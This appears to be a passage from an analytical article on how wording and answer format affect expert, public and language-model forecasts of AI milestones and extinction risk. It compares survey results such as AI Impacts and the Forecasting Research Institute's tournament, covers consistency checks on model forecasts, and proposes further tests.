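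This framing effect is large, but the change in opinion between surveys is still visible. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues got in 2022 from both formats combined.

### The same two formats for subjective experience

A second survey used both formats for a different milestone and did not find the same gap. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would exist that could experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. These are the median answers:

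| What respondents gave | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues also converted each person's answers into a curve and compared the median dates from the two formats. The difference was far from significant (p = .882), so chance alone would very often produce one at least as large. They report a single test of the formats rather than separate tests for researchers and the public.

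In the table, the two formats still disagree at the ends of the curves. Researchers who named years gave 2100 as the year when the chance reaches 90%, while those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%, a difference of 1.35 in log-odds. For 2034, the probability group gave the higher figure, 25%, compared with about 18% on a straight line between the other group's 10% and 50% answers. The probability answers therefore form a flatter curve, which crosses the other between those dates. A test that compares only the middles of the curves can miss this difference.

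Unsure people may react too little to the number in the question, which would fit both surveys. They would raise their probability too little when given a much later year, making the curve flat, and move the year too little when given a much higher probability, making it steep. The two curves would then give different 50% dates unless they cross at 50%. This is a conjecture, and the surveys also differ in subject and in the years they asked about.

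Dreksler and colleagues point out that respondents who had to name years could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. When asked separately for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, the public gave a median of 25%. At least half of them therefore put the chance of it ever happening at 75% or less, so they could not consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Among members of the public who had to name that year, the median answer was 2075.

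Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem in an older survey, run in 2012 and 2013. They asked experts for the years in which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and let them choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The survey had no fixed-years group for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the box helped.

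The missing box can't explain the HLMI gap at the low end, because a modest chance that HLMI never arrives would hardly change the year when its probability passes 10%.

### Guesses about what others believe

Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate other people's forecasts. Both researchers and the public tended to guess earlier dates than the actual medians, though each group estimated its own timeline accurately in the fixed-probabilities format. A report that presented these guesses as the respondents' own views would have made both groups seem to expect conscious machines sooner than they did.

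Asking researchers when a milestone will happen is a different question from asking when their colleagues expect it. A researcher can, without contradiction, expect the milestone in 2080 and think that most colleagues expect it in 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem in late 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel that later gave the 2050 date for AGI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days and weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

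The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally presented these figures as probabilities, with the average expert seeing a "23% chance" of rapid progress. A reader objected in the comments that the panelists had predicted a share of votes. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario answers 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. The institute accepted the point and corrected the announcement and the full report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

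The difference is easy to work out. Let p be a panelist's own probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would recognise it if it happened, and b the share that would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The share they should expect is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

An answer of 23% equals the panelist's own probability only in special cases, such as when the panel always judges correctly (a = 100%, b = 0%). Panelists who disagree greatly about AI can therefore give the same answer. If a panelist who answers 23% expects 90% of colleagues to recognise rapid progress and 20% to see it where there is none, their own probability is about 4%. If they expect 70% to recognise it and nobody to see it wrongly, their own probability is 33%.

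Even this assumes that panelists report an average over the possible outcomes. A panelist who is 60% sure of rapid progress, with the same shares of 90% and 20%, should expect an average share of 62%. But the most likely share is 90%, and a busy panelist might well write that instead.

A candidate's projected share of the vote can differ widely from their chance of winning. In 2016, forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning while projecting that she would take 56–60% of the electoral college vote, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*.

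It was sensible for the institute to ask about votes, because LEAP is meant to produce forecasts that people can check. There is no objective test of whether progress by 2030 was "rapid", but anyone can count the panel's votes. However, each answer mixes a view about AI with a view about colleagues. Asking for p as well as s would have separated the two.

No published test appears to have compared a language model's own probability of an AI scenario with its prediction of how experts would vote. An experimenter could use the formula to do this, by asking a model for p, a, b and s in separate conversations and checking whether s follows from the other three. If the model simply gave the same figure for p and s, it would be repeating the mistake in the institute's first announcement.

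### Consistency checks on model forecasts

There is much more evidence on whether a model's forecasts fit together. A consistency check consists of asking a model several related questions and comparing its answers with a rule of probability that every forecaster must obey. Nobody has to wait for the outcome, which is convenient for questions about 2047. Three rules matter most here:

- **Deadlines:** the probability that something happens by 2050 must be at least as high as the probability that it happens by 2040.
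- **Negation:** the probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.

A model shows a framing effect if its answers to two paraphrases of a question differ by more than its answers vary between runs, or if its probabilities that an event will and won't happen don't add up to 100%. These are framing effects because both questions in each pair are about the same event. A later deadline changes the question, so a higher probability is reasonable and only a lower one is a mistake.

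In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran early checks of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their benchmark included 50 questions that asked for predictions for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, much like the fixed-years format. They took the median of several runs to reduce noise. Both models were inconsistent even on simple checks such as negation.

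Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and put violations on a common scale. They imagined a trader who bets against the model's probabilities, and measured the profit that the trader could guarantee whatever happened. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

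If the two answers add up to 100%, V is zero. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failure. A ten-point error raises V more when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gave a 5% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of no extinction would score about 0.03. V is therefore better suited to small risks than a plain difference in percentage points.

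OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and the paraphrase check on 56%. It failed only 27% of the time when one event implied another, the general form of the deadline rule. This check is easier to pass because a model fails it only by giving the implied event a lower probability than the event that implies it.

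Consistent forecasts are not necessarily accurate. The more consistent forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested were generally more accurate, but the link was unreliable for paraphrase and negation, the two checks closest to a framing effect. On questions drawn from news articles, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.13 for paraphrase and −0.36 for negation. A model can pass both checks by answering 50% to every question, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

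These results are now mainly of historical interest, but later models have the same problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, with access to web search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from prediction markets and public datasets, and had another model write related versions of each.

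GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation had totals that missed 100% by roughly 22 percentage points. This figure is the square root of the average squared error, 0.047, so large misses count more heavily. Violations of the ordering rule, such as giving a candidate a better chance of winning by 5% than by 1%, averaged about two points. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-5.1 seems to have been much better at keeping forecasts in order than at making opposite forecasts add up to 100%.

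Some of this was run-to-run variation. When Yuan and colleagues combined ten runs of each question, violations of the adding-up rules fell by 42% and violations of the ordering rule by 53%. If the adding-up errors had been only independent noise, averaging ten runs would have cut their squares by 90%. As a rough estimate, the 42% fall suggests that a little under half of the squared error was noise and the rest was a lasting response to how the question was asked.

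They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This cut the negation error by 89% and the ordering violations by 83%, and made the forecasts 9.3% more accurate by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A general model given the same task without the training removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. Consistency can therefore hide a framing effect, because a model may give the same wrong number for both wordings.

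Unlike Yuan and colleagues, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency scores for most models, both on outcomes that exclude each other and on outcomes where one implies another. The results probably differ because the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* assigned probabilities to a listed set of outcomes for one event, so they could make those probabilities consistent, while Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast each question independently.

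In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask for related probabilities once in separate chats and once in a single chat. The single chat is the easier test because the model only has to agree with itself within one context. In their work on updating beliefs, models without reasoning broke the rules of probability, while modern reasoning models could calculate the exact probabilities when given the starting beliefs and the evidence. Inconsistent answers across separate chats may therefore come less from poor arithmetic than from the lack of one stable forecast behind them.

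Each researcher saw only one question format, so the experts' format gap is a difference between separate groups of people, much like a difference between a model's answers in separate conversations. A researcher who fills in chances for 10, 20 and 40 years on one page will naturally put them in rising order, and so will a model. That ordering does not show that either would give matching answers in another format.

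### Swapping a year for a probability

None of these studies tests the format gap itself, and no published study appears to have tested a model on an AI milestone in both formats. In the existing model forecasts, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 only for a year, and Kauk asked 241 models only for a probability. The consistency studies also mostly report the size of the violations, but comparing models with experts requires the direction of the violations.

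Experimenters can give a model a stricter version of the test than they can give a group of researchers. In one set of conversations, they would ask the model for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible. In new conversations, they would ask for the probability that HLMI will be feasible by that year, and a model with a settled belief should answer 50%.

The median researcher asked for a date put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median researcher asked for a probability at that date gave 30%. A model that responded as the researchers did would therefore give about 30% for the year to which it had itself assigned a 50% chance, a shift of −0.85 in log-odds. An answer of 70% would be an equally large framing effect in the opposite direction.

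Testing paraphrases of each question would show whether rewording alone changes the model's answers as much as switching format does. Both formats should also use calendar years or state today's date, because a model that is wrong about the current year will interpret "20 years from now" as the wrong year.

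## Wordings of the extinction question

AI Impacts asks researchers for a single probability of human extinction. The effect of wording is easier to isolate here than in timeline questions, which use two answer formats and require fitting a curve to the responses. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question, partly to learn how much the wording changes the answers.

### Four questions about catastrophe

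All three versions ask about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the deadline:

- The general question names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no deadline.
- The loss-of-control question names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and also sets no deadline.
- The 100-year question repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

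The general and loss-of-control questions date from 2022, and AI Impacts added the 100-year question in 2023.

Earlier in the survey, nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run impact of HLMI. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2022), the survey's lead author, explains in the blog post *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the survey included the newer questions because the levels of badness in this older one "seemed ambiguous in retrospect".

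These are the results for 2023:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The article's main text describes the results for the three extinction questions as the share of respondents who answered more than 10%, but a figure in its appendix labels them as the share who answered 10% or more. The figure's label must be right, because the loss-of-control group's median answer was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of the group had answered above 10%. The distinction matters because so many respondents give round numbers such as 10%.

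### Loss of control as a part of the whole

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe. There are others, such as terrorists using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. So

P(catastrophe from AI) = P(catastrophe from loss of control) + P(catastrophe from AI in any other way).

The last term can't be negative, so the loss-of-control question should never get a higher probability than the general one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) makes the same point, and calls the narrower event "necessarily less probable". (Strictly, the two could be equal, if loss of control were the only way.)

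The researchers' answers break this rule on all three measures in the table. They also broke it in 2022, when the medians were again 5% and 10% and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

One of the two explanations AI Impacts suggests is noise, since different random groups answered the two questions. Grace adds that the median lies close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who got the loss-of-control question. That difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

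The means are a better test of noise. With standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the two 2023 means is

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The observed difference was 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 difference was larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that it amounts to only 1.8 standard errors. Together, the two surveys make chance an unlikely explanation, though the effect is modest.

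The other explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. A machine escaping human control is the familiar story of AI catastrophe, while "future AI advances" doesn't bring to mind anything as specific. Naming the cause may also remind people of a danger they would otherwise have left out of their estimate. Either way, this would be a clear framing effect, because extinction from one specific AI-related cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general.

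Some respondents may also have misread the question, taking the inability to control AI as given and estimating only whether it would lead to extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that humans fail to control AI, and a 40% chance of extinction if they fail, should answer 16%, but would answer 40% on the mistaken reading. AI Impacts could check this by asking some respondents for the two probabilities separately.

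The means differ by 0.22 in log-odds, which is a minimum for the effect of the wording. If researchers believe that loss of control accounts for only half of the total risk, their mean answer to the narrower question should have been about 8%. An answer of 19.4% would then be too high by 1.0 in log-odds. The survey didn't ask how the risk divides among causes, so the true size of the effect is unknown.

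### Adding a 100-year deadline

Adding a 100-year limit changes what the question asks. The question without a limit also covers any catastrophe within a century, so answers to the 100-year question should be the same or lower, and they were. The median stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%. Chance could fairly easily explain the drop in the mean (1.7 standard errors), but less easily the drop in the share (2.5 standard errors).

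Taken literally, the means imply that about nine-tenths of the risk falls before 2123. This would make sense for people who expect machines to do every task by 2047, since the dangerous period would come well within the century. It fits less well with a forecast that full automation of labor won't reach a 50% chance until 2116. But the small drop could also mean that respondents paid little attention to the deadline, much as people who are unsure may react too little to the year in a timeline question. A 20-year version would help distinguish these explanations, because respondents who were thinking about timing should give a much lower number.

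AI Impacts uses the narrower questions to support a claim about the general risk. It argues that if the typical answer is at least 5% in three random groups, one asked about all time, one about the next 100 years, and one about loss of control alone, then the typical researcher must put the general risk at 5% or more. This is valid as a lower bound. However, the same reasoning applied only to the loss-of-control group gives a lower bound of 10%, twice the median answer when researchers are asked about the general risk directly. The answers therefore support a typical estimate of at least 5%, but they don't settle whether it is 5% or 10%.

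### Five kinds of impact instead of one probability

On the long-run impact question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general question. This is also surprising, because two differences between the questions should make the long-run answer higher. The long-run question is conditional on HLMI existing, whereas respondents to the general question have to allow for the possibility that it never will. "Extremely bad" also covers disasters short of extinction.

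A respondent could reasonably give a lower answer if they expect AI to cause a catastrophe before it reaches HLMI, or if they don't regard every kind of disempowerment as extremely bad. AI Impacts says it isn't entirely clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and notes that some wrote in risks other than extinction. The change in wording therefore partly changes the question, so a lower answer isn't strictly inconsistent.

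The answer format probably contributes to the difference between the two questions. A person with no firm view may start from 20% each when dividing 100% among five outcomes, but from 50% when asked about a single event. That would mostly affect the high answers, which is where the two questions differ, while their medians are identical. Only about one respondent in ten put 25% or more on an extremely bad outcome, whereas one in twenty gave at least 70% on the general question.

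The order of the questions may matter as well. In 2022 the long-run mean was 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general question. By 2023 it had fallen to 9%, while the general mean had hardly moved. If researchers had become less worried about AI, both should have fallen. AI Impacts changed the order of its questions in 2023, and half of that year's respondents considered more everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Those respondents may have been thinking of harms that belong under "on balance bad". This is only a guess, but it is easy to check because AI Impacts randomized who got those questions first and the anonymized data are public.

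*Forecasting AI Progress*, which surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys. The 2019 survey defined HLMI differently, but it also reached different people in a different year, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the definition.

### The shifts are smaller than for timelines

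Expressed in log-odds, most of these differences are much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations:

| Change of question | Shift in median | Shift in mean |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI to FAOL, chance within 20 years | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| General to loss of control | +0.75 | +0.22 |
| General to 100-year | 0 | −0.14 |
| General to long-run impact | 0 | −0.67 |

The 0.75 is close to the 0.85 between the two answer formats for HLMI mostly because of round numbers. Measured by the means, asking about loss of control has about a sixth of the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

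Groups of researchers differ by similar amounts. The median was 10% for people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 5% for those from Europe and North America. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

Still, these three wordings are a narrow test, because they all ask for a percentage and describe the outcome in the same words. Other changes, such as asking for odds and giving examples of rare events, have had far larger effects on the public's answers.

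### 241 models and one wording

The evidence on how models answer questions about extinction comes mainly from Kauk's study, which used only the general question. Kauk started with the catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many developers, removed duplicates to leave 344 models, and kept those described as general-purpose. The 241 models in the final analysis were released between May 2023 and November 2026, and half were less than about eight months old.

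At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23. Part of this difference arises because each model's figure is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered once. Going by Kauk's reliability figures, single runs would have had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, still a quarter of the researchers'.

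Kauk then looked for characteristics of models that went with higher or lower answers:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for the estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Price ten times higher | 1.29 | 1.16–1.43 |
| Released one year later | 1.06 | 0.92–1.22 |
| Chinese rather than US developer | 1.25 | 1.03–1.52 |
| No reasoning rather than medium | 1.05 | 1.00–1.11 |
| Maximum reasoning rather than medium | 1.07 | 0.99–1.15 |

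Price had the clearest relationship with the estimate. Expensive models are usually more capable, but price is only a rough proxy for capability and expensive models also differ in their training, so this relationship does not establish that a better understanding of AI raises the estimate. The difference between models from Chinese and US developers is less certain than it looks, because a joint test of all three regions (China, the US and the rest of the world) did not reach the usual significance threshold (P = 0.069).

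Newer models agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, but their estimates weren't higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. The closer agreement could reflect better knowledge or training on more of the same text, including published estimates.

More reasoning barely changed the models' best guess but widened their uncertainty. Compared with medium effort, the top of their 90% interval was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower without reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore seems to lead models to give more weight to high risks.

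Given four possible causes, the models chose "rogue AI", meaning loss of control, in 88% of answers. Another 10% named competitive pressure between developers or countries, about 1% named failures within organizations, and almost none named malicious use. But repeated runs all named the same cause in only 72% of combinations of model and reasoning setting.

These answers all come from one English prompt. The range from 3.5% to 15.8% shows how much models differ from one another, not how much any of them would change its answer if the question changed. Models could all answer close to 10% on one wording and close to 25% on another. Kauk lists the single prompt as a limitation and suggests varying the wording, language and context in later work. Kauk had run a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but did not analyze the answers.

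### Are models more worried than researchers?

Whether models look more worried about extinction than experts depends on which expert result one compares them with. The models' median of 10.0% and mean of 10.2% compare as follows:

| Researchers' question | By median | By mean |
|---|---|---|
| General | Models twice as high (10% and 5%) | Models lower (10.2% and 16.2%) |
| Loss of control | Equal (10% and 10%) | Models about half as high (10.2% and 19.4%) |
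| 100-year | Models twice as high (10% and 5%) | Models lower (10.2% and 14.4%) |
| Long-run impact | Models twice as high (10% and 5%) | Models slightly higher (10.2% and 9%) |

Only the comparison with the general question uses the same wording for models and researchers, so it is the most reliable, although the group with the higher median has the lower mean. The share giving at least 10% was 47% among the researchers and must be close to half among the models, whose median was 10.0%. By this measure, there is almost no difference between the two groups.

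The exact match with the loss-of-control question may be a coincidence, but the wording of Kauk's prompt could also explain it. The prompt listed four causes, including "the inherent difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans". Researchers who got the general question saw no such list, while those who got the loss-of-control question read a very similar idea. If mentioning loss of control raises models' estimates as it seems to raise people's, then Kauk's models were answering something between the two questions. Rerunning the prompt without the list would test this.

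The models' choice of cause also limits the probabilities they can consistently give for loss of control. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and ranks loss of control as the most likely of four main causes. Loss of control must then account for at least a quarter of the risk, so a consistent answer to the loss-of-control question lies between 2.5% and 10%. Kauk's figure of 88% doesn't narrow this range, because a model that rates loss of control only slightly more likely than competitive pressure could still name it every time.

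### Model answers to other questions

Models have given very different numbers when asked about AI risk in other ways, though not in controlled tests of wording. In *AI Roundtable Poll*, the software company Opper asked five models about the risk from superintelligent AI. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 settled on 26–50%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast gave more optimistic answers. All three higher answers are above the range that contained the middle 90% of Kauk's models.

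The difference is large enough to suggest that how a question is asked strongly affects models' answers. But the event in question was different, the answers were in broad ranges, and five models are a small sample. Any of these could have raised the figure. In particular, a question that assumes superintelligent AI should get a higher answer than one that doesn't.

A forum post called *LLM alignment experiment* comes closer to a controlled test because it kept most of the prompt fixed. It reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, gave different probability estimates when the prompt's assigned role or keywords changed, with eight runs for each of four conditions. This is evidence of prompt sensitivity, but AI Impacts did not vary roles or keywords when it questioned researchers, so there is no comparable result for experts.

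### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that the same difficulty arises with people. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey questions before and after the event. Soares and Greg Kestin, the physicist who moderated the discussion, wrote up the results.

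Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median of 5%. Possible reasons for the difference include the parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and the answer options.

Kestin and Soares replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. Only one range was below 5%, and it was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Anyone giving the researchers' median answer would have had to choose the second-lowest option. The middle option, which many people take to be the normal answer on a scale, was 40–60%, and the median response to this version fell in that range.

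Another question in the same survey suggests how much of the gap in risk estimates the choice of audience alone could explain. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in a question that used the exact words of a well-known 2023 statement. In a 2023 poll with the same wording, 70% of US voters agreed, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The audience differed from the voters by 1.7 in log-odds and from the undergraduates by 3.0. Its mean estimate of the risk differed from the researchers' by 1.7. The choice of audience could therefore plausibly have produced the whole gap, even if the parenthesis and the ranges had no effect. This isn't proof, since agreeing that something is a priority is different from estimating its probability, and neither comparison group consists of AI researchers.

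Comparing the audience's answers before and after the talk is more informative because the wording and the people stayed the same. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. That is a shift of 0.26, about the same as the difference between the general and loss-of-control questions among researchers. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Some of the change may reflect social pressure to agree with the speaker.

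The organizers could have measured the effect of the parenthesis by showing it to a random half of the audience. The audience would still have been unrepresentative, but equally so in both halves.

### Asking models the other versions

The subset rule makes it possible to test models without knowing the true risk. Each model would answer the general and loss-of-control questions in separate conversations, and a higher answer to the second would be an error. If models respond as the researchers did, those that average 10% on the general question should average about 12% on the loss-of-control question.

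Such a shift would be easy to detect. With run-to-run variation of about 4 points, 30 runs of each wording would be just enough to detect a 2-point shift in one model. With 241 models and five runs of each wording per model, the estimate of the average shift would be accurate to within about half a point.

The outcome isn't obvious from existing work. Yuan and colleagues found ordering violations of about two points in GPT-5.1. Violations of that size would matter little for most questions, but here they are close to the 3.2-point error in the researchers' means.

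The prompt should leave out the list of causes, since the list introduces loss of control to every model, whichever version of the question it gets. Some versions should have no published results for the models to copy, such as catastrophe through malicious use or catastrophe within 30 years. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

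Another check would be to ask a model about each of Kauk's four causes in a separate conversation, specifying that it must be the main cause. A catastrophe can have only one main cause, so the four answers should add up to no more than the answer to the general question. If a model gives 10% to the general question but 8%, 5%, 4% and 3% to the separate causes, for a total of 20%, naming the causes has doubled its estimate. AI Impacts could run the same check on researchers by asking a different random group about each cause and adding up the means.

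## Percentages, odds and example numbers

AI Impacts asks for a percentage in all of its extinction questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead, and showed them examples of rare events, their typical estimate of the risk of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. Nobody appears to have run the same test on AI experts or language models.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

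In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. Alongside the tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Its research director, Ezra Karger, explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that it recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

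The graduates first gave percentages. The institute then went back to the same group and showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. These are the medians:

| Risk by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Ratio | Shift in log-odds |
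|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | −13.6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | −13.3 |

The ratio in the first row is 0.05 × 15,000,000, or 750,000. The log-odds fall from −2.94 to −16.52. By medians, this shift is more than four times as large as the shift between the task and occupation questions for AI researchers. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

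The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. The graduates may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large any of the dangers is.

### Two changes at once

The institute changed the response scale and added example numbers at the same time, and either change could have lowered the answers. People usually see percentages in contexts such as elections and weather, where the figures are well between 1 and 99, and odds of one in many millions in contexts such as lotteries. The examples could have worked through anchoring, in which a number shown before or within a question pulls answers towards it.

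Separating the two requires four versions of the question, and the institute has results for two:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Let s be the effect of the scale alone, e the effect of the examples alone, and c any extra effect of combining them. The survey gives only one equation for these three unknowns, s + e + c = −13.6, so the scale could account for nearly all of the shift or none of it.

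The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Everyone gave a percentage first, and being asked the same thing again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Giving some people the odds version first would show whether the order mattered.

The institute later repeated the survey with the least likely examples removed. Karger reports that several respondents chose the lowest number on the new list. This is evidence that the examples matter for at least some people, though he doesn't say how many or give a new median. He suggests that these respondents may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may be choosing the lowest number to say they think the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, 1 in 15 million is not really an estimate, and a list that ended at 1 in a billion would have produced a much smaller number.

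Changing the scale and adding examples did not change the event in question, and the chance of being struck by lightning is not evidence about the chance of extinction. The shift is therefore a framing effect, regardless of how much the scale and the examples each contributed.

### Which answer did people believe?

The same survey asked about humanity's future in two other ways, which allows a rough check. In a write-up with the institute, Bridget Williams reports that the graduates' median estimates were 2500 for the year of human extinction and 9 billion for the number of future births.

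Suppose that the risk is the same every year and that the chance of extinction reaches 50% in 2500, 478 years after the survey. The chance of extinction by 2100 is then

1 − 0.5<sup>78/478</sup> ≈ 11%.

This is about twice the 5% that the graduates gave as a percentage. It is compatible with 1 in 15 million only if almost all of the risk comes after 2100. The answer about births is more pessimistic. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take 70 years, so the last person would be born in the early 2090s unless birth rates fell steeply. Williams also finds the figure too pessimistic, even for people who expect extinction in 2500.

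These comparisons use medians, and the median respondent to one question may not be the median respondent to another. But the answers are so far apart that most of the graduates probably had no settled probability in mind and came up with one to fit each question.

Karger suspects that people who give a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He cites, for example, an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls it, she called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. If he is right, the example numbers may have helped people express what they already believed, which would make the odds answers the better ones. But the example numbers may equally have replaced one arbitrary answer with another.

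No one can score a forecast of extinction, so Karger proposes testing the formats on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings. By September 2024 his colleague Pavel Atanasov had begun a large experiment of this kind. Among the first few hundred participants, some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this result might not hold up.

### Are expert estimates anchored too?

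The experts and superforecasters in the tournament also answered in percentages. Their median chances of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, compared with 2% for the public. If a different format can lower the public's figure to 1 in 30 million, the experts' figures might fall as well. So might the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how that survey framed its question but does not test another version.

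An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, answered this argument soon after the results came out. The size of the effect had surprised the whole team, but the employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The second point has some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on questions with known outcomes, the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

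A smaller effect could still matter. If the odds version moved AI researchers only a tenth as much as the public in log-odds, their 5% would become 1.3%. For comparison, AI experts in the tournament went from 6% to 3% over several months of debate, a log-odds shift of −0.72. Karger is not sure the debate caused that shift.

The tournament's raw data contain better evidence that asking for percentages does not confine experts to answers between 1% and 99%. AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.0001%. A few superforecasters went below one in a billion even for 2100. Respondents who thought the risk was tiny were evidently willing to enter very small percentages. Others who had only a vague sense that the risk was low may still have stopped at 1%.

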